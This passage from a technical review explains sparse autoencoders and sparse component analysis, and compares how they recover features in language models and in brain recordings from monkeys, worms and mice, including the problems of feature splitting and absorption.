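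The L1 penalty also makes the latents too small. A reader of Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, gave an example. If the correct value is 2 and λ is 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5. In general, the loss is lowest when f is λ/2 below the correct value, and any feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. TopK needs no such penalty, so it avoids this error.

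During training, some latents stop responding to any input. A ReLU that always outputs zero passes back a zero gradient, so these dead latents can't recover on their own. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

A one-step encoder is less accurate than a search when several features are active. Bricken and colleagues chose it anyway, partly because it can process billions of activation vectors. They were also concerned that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the network can't access. The network's next layer also computes weighted sums of the activity and applies simple nonlinearities, so an encoder of the same kind is a fairer test of what that layer could use.

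### Sparsity in place of a bottleneck

An ordinary autoencoder with fewer latents than units must find structure in the activity to compress it. With more latents than units, it can copy its input. For each unit, one latent computes ReLU(xᵢ) and another ReLU(−xᵢ), and the decoder subtracts the second from the first to recover xᵢ. A layer of 512 units needs 1,024 latents for this, or 512 if the activity is never negative, as after a ReLU. The reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary contains only the individual units.

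A low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an overcomplete autoencoder has found meaningful features. In Conjecture's experiments on synthetic data, a weak sparsity penalty gave good reconstructions but wrong features. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* describes ordinary sparse autoencoders as degenerating into near-exact copying of their input without a sparsity penalty.

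The L1 penalty discourages copying the neurons. In the previous section's example, two neurons represented three features with directions 120° apart. When the second feature is active at strength 1, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). Copying the two neurons separately gives an L1 penalty of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while a dictionary containing the feature's own direction gives a penalty of 1.

The same comparison works in any number of dimensions. If all the columns of D have length 1, the triangle inequality gives

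‖x‖ = ‖f₁D₁ + … + fₘDₘ‖ ≤ f₁ + … + fₘ

so an exact reconstruction can't have a penalty below the length of x. It reaches that minimum only if x lies along a single dictionary direction. Training therefore tends to place directions where the activity vectors are concentrated. This helps when one feature is active at a time, but it can mislead when features often occur together. Two perpendicular features that are both active at strength 1 cost 2 with separate latents, while a latent for the combination costs only 1.41. A large dictionary can therefore include directions for common combinations that the network represents as separate features.

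A sparse autoencoder replaces the narrow bottleneck with sparsity, which keeps most latents inactive on any given input. PCA with 20 components describes every input with the same 20 directions, so all its reconstructions lie in one 20-dimensional subspace. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents, 20 of them active at a time, can use a different 20 for each input. Its reconstructions lie in a huge number of subspaces, which together can span the whole space.

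Which latents are active also carries information. Specifying 20 out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, in addition to the 20 values, so comparing 20 active latents with 20 principal components isn't entirely fair to PCA, even though both use 20 numbers.

### From made-up features to a language model

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the AI company Conjecture were among the first to argue for using this method to undo superposition. They pointed out that dimensionality reduction finds at most d directions, so it must miss or merge some features if a network has more than d. They expected sparse coding to do better because only a few features are likely to be active at once.

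One experiment tested a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers scored the result by finding the learned direction most similar to each true one and averaging the similarities. The autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions over an almost tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, and a dictionary could in principle do well on both with the wrong directions.

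Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the Conjecture team looked for ways to judge a dictionary without them. In the artificial data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Two separately trained dictionaries agreed most when the smaller one was the right size. The team reasoned that because there are many wrong dictionaries and only one right one, agreement suggests that the learned features are correct.

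In a small six-layer language model, these signs were inconclusive. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The report mentioned very weak evidence for more than 100,000 features in a model with a width of 256. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number, because many readers took it too seriously, and suspected that the autoencoders needed more training.

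Bricken and colleagues used much more data and a simpler model, a transformer with a single layer. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the layer's 512 neurons. Of those latents, 168 never activated in 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million.

One latent responds to text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, and 98% when the activation is strong. No single neuron responds in the same way, so a researcher who examined the neurons one by one would have missed this feature. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in the latent's direction.

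Removing this latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding the latent at a high value made the model write in Arabic script. The autoencoder learned only from the layer's activity, so it had no information about these effects. A dictionary learned from a second model, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91). The researchers picked this example partly because it is easy to check automatically, so it may not be typical.

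Replacing the neurons' activity with the reconstruction shows how much of the layer the dictionary covers. With 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty, it kept 94.5%. This is probably the clearest benefit of a larger dictionary in these results, although more latents should improve the reconstruction even if some only split the same features more finely.

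### Larger dictionaries

Dictionaries soon became much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on activity from GPT-4 and found that TopK, with some other changes, left few of them dead.

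Researchers have since used these dictionaries to look for concepts in a model, steer what it writes and trace how one feature leads to another. Tracing often relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a network from its input instead of rebuilding the activity they receive. By 2026, sparse autoencoders had become a standard tool, according to *Bilinear autoencoders*, which studies a recent open model, Qwen 3.5.

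### Comparisons with neurons and components

An interpretable latent is impressive only if simpler methods don't give equally interpretable results. The first comparisons used an automated test similar to the one that O'Neill and colleagues later used on GPT-2. A language model describes the text excerpts that activate a latent. A language model then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other excerpts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Researchers can score a neuron, a principal component or a random direction in the same way.

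*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forum post from July 2023, compares how interpretable sparse autoencoder latents and other directions are in a layer of 2,048 neurons in the small language model Pythia-70M. The latents scored higher than single neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components. The first 30 or so principal components were also highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons. This may be because each later component has to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, even if the network's features are not perpendicular to each other.

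The dictionary in that test had 2,048 latents, as many as the layer had neurons, so its advantage can't have come from being overcomplete.

The latents' thresholds, which remove weak activity, might also have explained their better scores, since the neurons and random directions had none. The post tests this by removing the latents' thresholds and by adding thresholds to the other directions. The latents still scored better without thresholds, and the other directions improved only slightly, if at all, with them. The learned directions themselves therefore seem to account for most of the difference in scores.

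The post also shows how the score can mislead. In the residual stream, the running list of values that each transformer layer reads and adds to, the latents scored no higher than single units. But the test mixed excerpts that strongly activate a unit with randomly chosen ones. Some units stay active throughout an excerpt, for instance when it is full of numbers. A vague description such as "numeric values" is enough to separate those excerpts from the rest, even if it can't predict which words in an excerpt matter. When the two kinds of excerpt were scored separately, the latents did best on both.

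In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to every layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. They used dictionaries with twice as many latents as units and tested 150 directions for each method. The latents clearly outperformed the alternatives in the early layers, but they were about level with independent components in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. The researchers suggest that later features may be harder to describe from the input text alone because their main role is to influence the output.

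Individual scores varied widely. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57 and the worst scored −0.11, which means its description was useless. The average was about 0.31. A dictionary can therefore be more interpretable than neurons overall and still contain many latents that nobody can describe well.

Independent component analysis (ICA) was the best of the alternatives, and it may have been at a disadvantage. One of the researchers said in the comments on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post announcing the paper, that ICA had 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders because their ICA software was slow. The researcher doubted that more data would help much, because this form of ICA can't find more components than units and so has no room for rare features.

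ICA's good performance also suggests that sparsity is what matters, because ICA relies on factors that aren't normally distributed, and sparse features aren't. Cunningham and colleagues found that latents with more skewed activity tended to have higher scores, although the correlation was only 0.20.

Experiments that varied the dictionary's size give the most direct evidence on whether it needs to be overcomplete. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer had units were about as interpretable as larger ones, but they were worse at reconstructing the activity. This suggests that sparsity makes the individual latents interpretable, and that extra latents let the dictionary cover more of what the layer represents.

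A separate experiment measured how precisely each method could locate the cause of a behaviour. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the latents. They copied those latents into the original run, a few at a time, and measured how close the output came to the Vanessa version. In a layer of the larger Pythia-410M, getting equally close took fewer latents than principal components, and smaller changes to the model's activity.

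An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, so learning a dictionary wasn't enough by itself. However, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activity less accurately, so some of the difference between the two outputs remained even after the researchers had copied every latent. The loss of information can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

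Bricken and colleagues compared their 4,096 latents only with single neurons. One researcher scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activity. Neurons often look coherent at their highest values and incoherent at lower ones, so testing only the highest would have made them seem more interpretable than they are. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the judge couldn't guess what a neuron represented.

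Another automated test examined each latent's effect on the output. Anthropic's model Claude read a description based on the inputs that activate a latent, then had to say which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than a description of the inputs alone, since it links what activates a latent to what the latent does. But the comparison can't separate the effects of sparsity and overcompleteness, because the dictionary differed from the neurons in both.

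### Simple probes and steering

Later studies compared sparse autoencoders with methods that use labelled examples, and the results were much less favourable. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a named property, such as whether a text is in French, from a layer's activity. Its input can be either the layer's d units or the autoencoder's m latents. The latents are computed from the units, so they contain no information that the units lack. They can help only by making the property easier to learn, for example when there are few labelled examples and a single latent already matches the property.

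In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on latents improve on ordinary methods, which included logistic regression on the raw activity and on its principal components. They used 113 data sets and the conditions where latents seemed most likely to help, in which examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, or the test data differed from the training data. Probes on latents performed best on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

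A team at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from the training data. A single latent did much worse. A probe that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of requests but was clearly worse on new ones. Sparsity may have been the problem here, since the chosen latents covered only part of what distinguishes a harmful request.

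Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activity, usually by adding a direction to it. A simple way to get a direction is to subtract the average activity on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared many methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Subtracting averages was among the best ways to detect a concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detection or steering, even though the concepts came from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents.

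Part of the problem was how researchers chose the latents. A latent that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead selected latents by their effect on the output. This made steering two to three times as effective and brought it close to methods that learn from labelled examples.

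Reconstruction error also affects edits to latents. If a researcher edits a latent and then decodes the result, the model receives the reconstruction in place of its own activity. *RAVEL* points out that converting activity to latents and back is lossless only if the reconstruction is perfect. Cunningham and colleagues avoided most of this error by adding only the change in each latent to the original activity.

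In 2026, researchers questioned what good scores mean. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

We can learn little from the results on probing and steering about whether a network has more features than neurons. The methods that did best find one direction for each concept that someone has already labelled, without using a sparse code or a dictionary of any particular size. A researcher with 10,000 labelled concepts could find 10,000 such directions in a layer of 4,096 units. *AxBench* and the probing studies are evidence against using sparse autoencoders for tasks where labels are available.

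*Position* argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A probe can't do this because somebody has to name the concept first. PCA and ICA need no labels either, so they are the more relevant competitors. Early comparisons mostly favoured the sparse dictionaries, but they used small models and mostly measured how well people or language models could describe a latent.

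## Sparse factors in brain recordings

The results of Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sparse dictionaries can be useful even when they aren't overcomplete. Neuroscientists have mostly used sparsity this way, looking for factors that are active only some of the time but expecting fewer factors than neurons.

### Sparsity and dictionary size

The number of factors and the number active at once are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

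| | fewer factors than neurons | more factors than neurons |
|---|---|---|
| dense factors | PCA, factor analysis, ordinary autoencoders with a bottleneck | autoencoders with neither a bottleneck nor a sparsity penalty, overcomplete ICA |
| sparse factors | sparse component analysis, PCA followed by a varimax rotation, small sparse autoencoders | overcomplete sparse coding, most sparse autoencoders for language models |

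The methods in the top right are of little use for finding factor values, because the autoencoders can copy their input and overcomplete ICA can determine the dictionary but not the values. Conventional ICA belongs on the left because it finds no more components than there are units, as Shi and colleagues note. It could go in either row because it requires factors that aren't normally distributed, and such factors may or may not be sparse.

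Sparse PCA belongs in the top row despite its name, because it limits how many neurons each factor affects but allows every factor to be active all the time.

Interpretability researchers have also used sparse factors without an overcomplete dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites 2021 work in which Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers this way, two years before overcomplete sparse autoencoders became popular.

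### Sparse component analysis

The most developed method of this kind for brain recordings is sparse component analysis (SCA). Zimnik, An and colleagues first described it in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, a 2024 preprint whose final version appeared in *Neuron* in 2026.

The premise is that one brain area performs several computations, such as preparing a movement and carrying it out. If their timing can vary independently, a factor that belongs to only one computation will be inactive part of the time, while a factor that mixes two will be active during both. The unmixed factors should therefore be sparser, even if they aren't very sparse in absolute terms.

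SCA is a linear autoencoder. For the activity xₜ at time t, the encoder computes the factor values fₜ = Uxₜ + c, and the decoder rebuilds the activity as Dfₜ + b. Training minimizes

Σ wₜ‖xₜ − (Dfₜ + b)‖² + λ Σ |fₜᵢ| + γ Σ (Dᵢ·Dⱼ)²

where the last sum runs over all i ≠ j, and every column of D has length 1.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The weights wₜ are larger at times when the neurons are less active overall. Without them, the strong activity during a movement would count for much more than the weaker activity during preparation. The second term is the L1 penalty from sparse autoencoders, applied to absolute values because these factors can be negative. The third term penalizes overlap between the factors' directions. By default, the sparsity penalty starts at only 10% of the reconstruction error, so sparser factors can't make up for a much less accurate reconstruction.

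The sparsity term addresses the rotation problem in factor analysis. For example, two factors that are never active together might have values (1, 0) while the first is active and (0, 1) while the second is. The sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, is 1 in both cases. Rotating the factors by 45°, and the dictionary to compensate, leaves the reconstruction unchanged but turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which raises the L1 norm to √2, or about 1.41. Only the sparsity term distinguishes the two solutions, and it is lower for the original factors.

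Musacchio's tutorial *Sparse component analysis* shows that rotation alone can bring PCA's components closer to the processes that generated the data. It simulates noisy neurons that mix two partly overlapping processes. PCA finds the right plane but the wrong axes within it, and its components correlate with the true processes at about 0.63 on average. Rotating the components to make them as sparse as possible raises this to about 0.85.

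This fails if the factors are active together too much of the time. Suppose each factor is active at strength 1 for 100 milliseconds, and both are active together for τ of those milliseconds. The L1 norm of the original factors, added up over time, is always 200. After a 45° rotation, a moment with one active factor costs 1.41 instead of 1. But a moment with both active also costs only 1.41, because the point (1, 1) now lies on one of the axes. The total is therefore

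1.41 × (200 − τ)

This drops below 200 when τ exceeds about 58.6 milliseconds. Zimnik and colleagues therefore put the limit at an overlap of about 58%. Above that overlap, the sparsest solution has one factor for what the two processes have in common and another for their difference. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias towards common combinations.

Zimnik and colleagues consider this limit acceptable, and perhaps even desirable. If two factors are nearly always active together, it isn't clear that they are separate processes, and only an experiment that varies their timing could settle the question. The factors SCA finds therefore also depend on the task.

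### Results in monkeys, worms and an artificial network

The clearest test used recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys, with 124 units from one and 130 from the other. Each monkey held its hand at a central point, saw one of eight targets and waited for a signal. It then reached for the target, held its hand there and returned to the centre. Earlier studies had found separate factors for preparing a reach and carrying it out, and more recent ones had found factors for holding a posture.

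Most single neurons and principal components were active during several of these stages. SCA was given no information about the stages, but each of its eight factors was active mainly during one of them. For every factor, more than 60% of the variance between reach directions occurred in a single stage. The factors explained almost exactly as much of the activity as PCA did.

The researchers then gave an older method the boundaries between the stages and used its factors as a reference. When they reconstructed each SCA factor from the reference factors for a single stage, the average R² was 0.93. For principal components it was 0.79, not much better than the 0.72 for randomly rotated ones.

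A sparsity penalty might create separate stages even where none exist. To check, the researchers applied SCA only to the waiting period, when preparatory activity is fairly steady. They divided the period into three parts, and the SCA factors were no more concentrated in individual parts than the principal components were.

Other methods that favour sparse factors also separated the stages. On a score with a maximum of 2, non-negative matrix factorization matched SCA at 1.30, PCA followed by a varimax rotation scored 1.12, and ICA scored 1.05. But non-negative matrix factorization explained much less of the variance because it can't represent activity that both rises above and falls below a baseline. PCA, factor analysis and sparse PCA mixed the stages. This suggests that separating the stages depends on sparsity in the factors' activity, not on a particular algorithm or a limit on the number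 of neurons per factor.

In a second task, two monkeys turned a hand pedal for between half a cycle and seven cycles. SCA found separate factors for preparation, steady pedalling and posture, and others that became active about half a second before the monkey stopped. The same factors were active in four-cycle and seven-cycle movements, but steady pedalling lasted longer in the seven-cycle ones. Each preparatory factor accounted for only 1–2% of the explained variance, so a researcher who kept only the largest components could easily have missed it.

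In a third task, monkeys pedalled with the left arm, the right arm or both. Most neurons in the motor cortex were active when either arm moved, but SCA found separate left-arm and right-arm factors. Both sets were active when both arms moved. The neurons' mixed selectivity therefore hid a simpler structure in the population. This structure wasn't perfectly additive, because a few factors were active only when both arms moved, and the total variance during those movements was lower than the sum of the variances for each arm alone.

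The monkey results mostly come from activity averaged over many repetitions. The worm data were harder to work with because each recording covered a single mating session. Calcium imaging, which makes cells glow more brightly when active, recorded 49 to 54 identified neurons in each of eight male *C. elegans* worms. Software classified the worms' behaviour into 12 types, such as turning and copulation.

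The researchers measured each factor's correlation with the behaviour it matched best. These correlations averaged 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for principal components. Choosing the best match inflates both averages. That alone shouldn't favour SCA, but many of the behaviours are brief, so briefly active factors may match them better even if they don't correspond to separate computations.

Stronger evidence comes from the factors for turning, which relied heavily on PVV, a neuron that earlier experiments had shown to drive turning. The researchers also applied the weights from one worm to the activity of another and compared the result with the second worm's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.34 for SCA and 0.29 for PCA, a small but statistically significant difference.

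Finally, the researchers applied SCA to an artificial network with 128 units that had learned 15 tasks. Driscoll and colleagues had previously found that such networks reuse a few component computations across tasks. In this network, single units were active in many of them. SCA found one set of factors that followed the relevant stimulus, another that followed the decision and a third that changed abruptly when it was time to respond.

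When the correct response was the direction opposite the stimulus, a decision factor's activity reversed. The activity of a factor that only stored the stimulus would have stayed the same. The researchers inferred the network's strategy from the factors' activity, but did not change the factors to see whether the output changed as expected.

### Asking for too many factors

In all these data sets, the researchers looked for fewer factors than they had recorded neurons or units:

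| data | units | factors requested |
|---|---|---|
| reaching, two monkeys | 124 and 130 | 8, 16 or 24 |
| pedalling with one arm, two monkeys | 116 and 117 | 40 |
| pedalling with one or both arms, two monkeys | 738 and 586 | 50 |
| mating, eight worms | 49–54 | 15 |
| artificial network with 15 tasks | 128 | 25 |

Zimnik and colleagues contrast SCA with traditional sparse coding, which usually has more dimensions than inputs, whereas SCA "finds a lower-dimensional representation". They don't expect SCA to be very informative about activity that sparse coding describes well. SCA therefore keeps the assumption of few factors and adds sparsity to it.

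Requesting more factors had little effect when the orthogonality term was included. In the reaching data, factors beyond about the twentieth looked mostly like noise. Without the orthogonality term, factors kept splitting into new ones with increasingly similar directions.

Outward and return reaches, which use partly the same dimensions of neural activity, show the problem. On an index where 1 means identical dimensions, their overlap was 0.43 in one monkey, compared with about 0.1 for waiting and reaching. The researchers requested 50 factors and counted how many of those for carrying out a reach were active in both directions. By a fairly loose criterion, 78% were shared in SCA, 56% in non-negative matrix factorization and 26% in ICA, which has no orthogonality term.

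A small example shows why sparsity encourages such splitting. Suppose outward reaches produce the activity (1, 0) and return reaches produce (0.8, 0.6). With the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both reaches use the first factor, and the L1 norms of their factor values add up to 1 + 1.4 = 2.4. If the second direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead, each reach has its own factor, and the total falls to 2. Both pairs of directions reconstruct the activity perfectly. The sparsity term favours the pair with separate factors, and only the penalty on that pair's overlap of 0.8 favours the perpendicular pair.

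An overcomplete dictionary can't avoid overlap in this way. With m factors and d neurons, the squared overlaps in the third term add up to at least m²/d − m, by the argument behind the Welch bound. For 248 factors and 124 neurons, that minimum is 248. Using more factors than neurons would therefore mean weakening or replacing the term that protects SCA from splitting. Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have no such term, so they are also prone to splitting.

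Even without the orthogonality term, linear SCA couldn't recover more independent factors than neurons, because each factor is a weighted sum of the d neurons' activity plus a constant. Apart from the constants, any factor beyond the first d independent ones would be a weighted sum of those. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit because its ReLU or TopK step makes the latents a nonlinear function of the activity.

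### Nonlinear sparse component analysis

Zimnik and colleagues also developed a nonlinear version, which they describe as a sparse autoencoder with added orthonormality penalties. The encoder and decoder are small neural networks with one hidden layer each. The loss has the same three terms, but the third applies to the weights in every layer of the decoder.

On the one-arm pedalling data, this version found the same types of factor as linear SCA, but it needed only 10 dimensions to explain more than 70% of the variance in held-out data, while linear SCA needed 40. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the shape of the neurons' responses. Many neurons' firing rates rose and fell with the rhythm of the pedalling, but a firing rate can't fall below zero, so the bottom of the wave was cut off. The cut-off wave contains faster rhythms, which a linear model needs extra factors to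 reproduce.

Both figures come from the same recordings, so neither is a direct count of the variables the motor cortex uses. The number of factors depends on which relationships between factors and neurons the model allows. A nonlinear decoder can reduce the number even when the factors stay much the same. With a nonlinear decoder added, the factors from linear SCA predicted activity almost as well as those from nonlinear SCA.

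An autoencoder with the same design, but without the sparsity and orthogonality terms, mixed the stages of the movement. It also predicted held-out activity less well, especially with many dimensions, probably because it fitted more of the noise. The sparsity penalty may therefore help estimate the factors as well as interpret them.

Nonlinear SCA is a sparse autoencoder in a broad sense, but it differs from those in the previous section. Its decoder is nonlinear, so a factor doesn't have one fixed direction in the space of activation vectors. It also isn't overcomplete, since it uses 10 factors to describe more than 100 neurons.

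### Interpretability methods on neural data

Some researchers have applied sparse dictionaries developed for language models to the brain. *NLDisco*, a 2025 workshop paper by Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, presents a software pipeline for this. According to the *NLDisco* tutorial, the pipeline uses sparse autoencoders to find latents in neural recordings that correspond to specific behavioural or environmental variables. The dictionary is therefore trained on recorded neural activity rather than on a model of the neurons.

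The *NLDisco* abstract reports that the pipeline recovered the true features of a synthetic data set. This is a useful check on the software, but it isn't evidence about the number of factors in a brain. The abstract doesn't give the ratio of latents to neurons, and the name "sparse autoencoder" doesn't imply a particular ratio, as nonlinear SCA shows.

Tolooshams and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of sparse dictionary in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*. Their method describes a recording as brief response shapes that recur at a few moments. In midbrain dopamine neurons, it separated a signal for salience (how noticeable an event is) from one for reward prediction error (the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets).

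This dictionary consists of patterns over time, so its size isn't directly comparable to the number of neurons. Recording even one neuron over many time steps gives many data values, and two signals with different shapes or timing can be separable within them. Methods such as PCA and the usual sparse autoencoder treat each moment as a separate activation vector, so they don't use this temporal information. The result therefore supports the idea that a neuron can carry several signals, but it isn't an example of an overcomplete dictionary across neurons.

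*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) follows the language-model approach most closely. It describes a sparse autoencoder trained on POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing and doing from the activity of its visual cortex. POYO+ had been trained on hundreds of recording sessions across 256 mice. The sparse autoencoder received the 64 values that POYO+ computes just before its final prediction. It had 192 latents, and the best version kept 20 active.

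This dictionary had 192 features, more than the transformer's 64 dimensions but far fewer than the neurons recorded across hundreds of imaging sessions. The transformer compressed the recordings, and the sparse autoencoder then expanded the result. The autoencoder's features therefore come from a model that predicts stimuli from brain activity, and they may differ from those the mouse's cortex uses.

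Replacing the model's activity with the reconstruction made its predictions modestly less accurate. The mice watched striped patterns that moved in one of eight directions and changed at one of five speeds. POYO+ identified the direction and the speed correctly about 45% of the time each, and more than 40% of the time with the reconstruction. Guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed. For the mice's running speed, R² fell from about 0.57 to 0.52.

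The latents were also more selective. The median latent responded to 40% of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for the model's original dimensions. This is partly because the design allows at most 20 latents to be active at a time. The researchers also measured the responses against the model's predictions, which were wrong more than half the time, instead of the patterns the mice saw.

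Removing latents is a better test of what they do. When Freeman and colleagues removed the latents for one direction of movement, the model became worse at identifying that direction but changed little on the others. They also used the latents to identify which of two types of inhibitory cell the activity came from. Removing the latents associated with one type, called SST, reduced the accuracy for SST cells from 73% to 56% and had no significant effect on the other type. Some information about SST cells remained because some of the other latents represented a mixture of the two types.

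Researchers have also applied a similar approach to electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) interprets sparse-autoencoder features from a model trained on EEG, using existing recordings that the researchers altered with signal processing. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of very many cells, so the number of features in the dictionary can't be compared with a number of recorded neurons.

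### Noise and limited data

An overcomplete dictionary is much harder to train on neurons than on a language model. The reaching data from one monkey consisted of 124 units at 2,048 time points, or about 254,000 activity values. A sparse autoencoder with eight latents for each neuron, as in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, would have 992 latents. Its encoder and decoder would contain about 246,000 weights, almost one for every value in the data, whereas SCA with eight factors has fewer than 2,000 weights.

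Even this comparison overstates the amount of data. The researchers had smoothed the activity over time, so neighbouring time points were very similar, and all the points came from the same eight reaches. The text Bricken and colleagues used was far more varied. With only eight movements, the active factors may always appear in the same few combinations.

Noise adds to the problem because a neuron's response to the same stimulus changes from trial to trial, whereas a language model produces the same activity every time it reads the same text. A large dictionary can have latents that each represent a single neuron, and these reproduce that neuron's own noise along with the signal.

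Averaging over trials reduces noise, but it blurs any event whose timing varies between trials, and it can't add new stimuli or movements. When Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to single trials with little smoothing, it returned noise rather than convincing but false factors. They consider missed distinctions a bigger risk. SCA clearly separated preparation from movement with all 124 neurons from one monkey, but with only 20, some factors were active during both. They expect the number of neurons needed to grow with the number of factors.

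The most useful check is to predict the activity of neurons left out of the fit, because noise specific to one neuron can't help predict another. Zimnik and colleagues fitted SCA to 90% of the neurons in the reaching data. They used seven of the eight reach directions to learn how the remaining neurons depended on the factors, then predicted those neurons' activity for the eighth direction. The predictions stopped improving at about 20 factors. This is good evidence that more linear factors wouldn't have helped with these data, but it doesn't rule out a larger set of sparse factors, because linear SCA can't represent more independent factors than neurons.

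The same check could compare sparse autoencoders with fewer latents than neurons to ones with more. If the larger autoencoders predicted new neurons and new movements better, their extra latents would have to capture something that the neurons share. Zhou and Klindt's macaque test doesn't make this comparison. Even a clear advantage for the larger autoencoders would only show that useful latents outnumber the recorded neurons, not that they outnumber all the neurons in the area.

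## Whether the extra features belong to the network

The researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, so its size alone doesn't show how many features a layer represents. If an autoencoder with 131,072 latents describes a layer of 512 units, the layer may represent tens of thousands of features, or the autoencoder may have split a much smaller number into finer pieces.

### Feature splitting and absorption

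Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

The three latents looked like duplicates at first, but each covered a different part of base64 text. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that encode readable text. The digit latent favoured other base64 characters over another digit as the next token, which makes sense because two digits in a row would have formed a single token. These distinctions seem real, and nobody had thought to look for them. It is harder to judge the more than one hundred latents that a larger dictionary had for the word "the" in different contexts.

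Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain a definite set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. If so, a smaller dictionary would summarize each cluster with fewer, broader latents, so choosing the wrong size would do little harm. But latents didn't always divide neatly as the dictionaries grew, and some merged with others.

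Splitting can also occur when there are no further features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that used points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two features. For sparsity penalties up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents. A lower loss from a larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the data contain more features.

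A related problem, absorption, leaves gaps in a latent's activity. Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions. Whenever the second is active, so is the first. If both features have strength 1, two dictionaries can reconstruct the activity perfectly:

| word | latents without absorption | latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
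| "sun" | S: 1 | S: 1 |
| "short" | S: 1, "short": 1 | S: 0, "short": 1.41 |
| L1 penalty for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the latent for "short" points in the combined direction of both features, and the S latent does not activate on that word. The sparsity penalty favours this solution. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the S latent would see nothing wrong, because they all start with S.

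Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B, according to Shi and colleagues. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, but missed "short". Setting the latent for "short" to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent, so that latent had been carrying the first-letter information.

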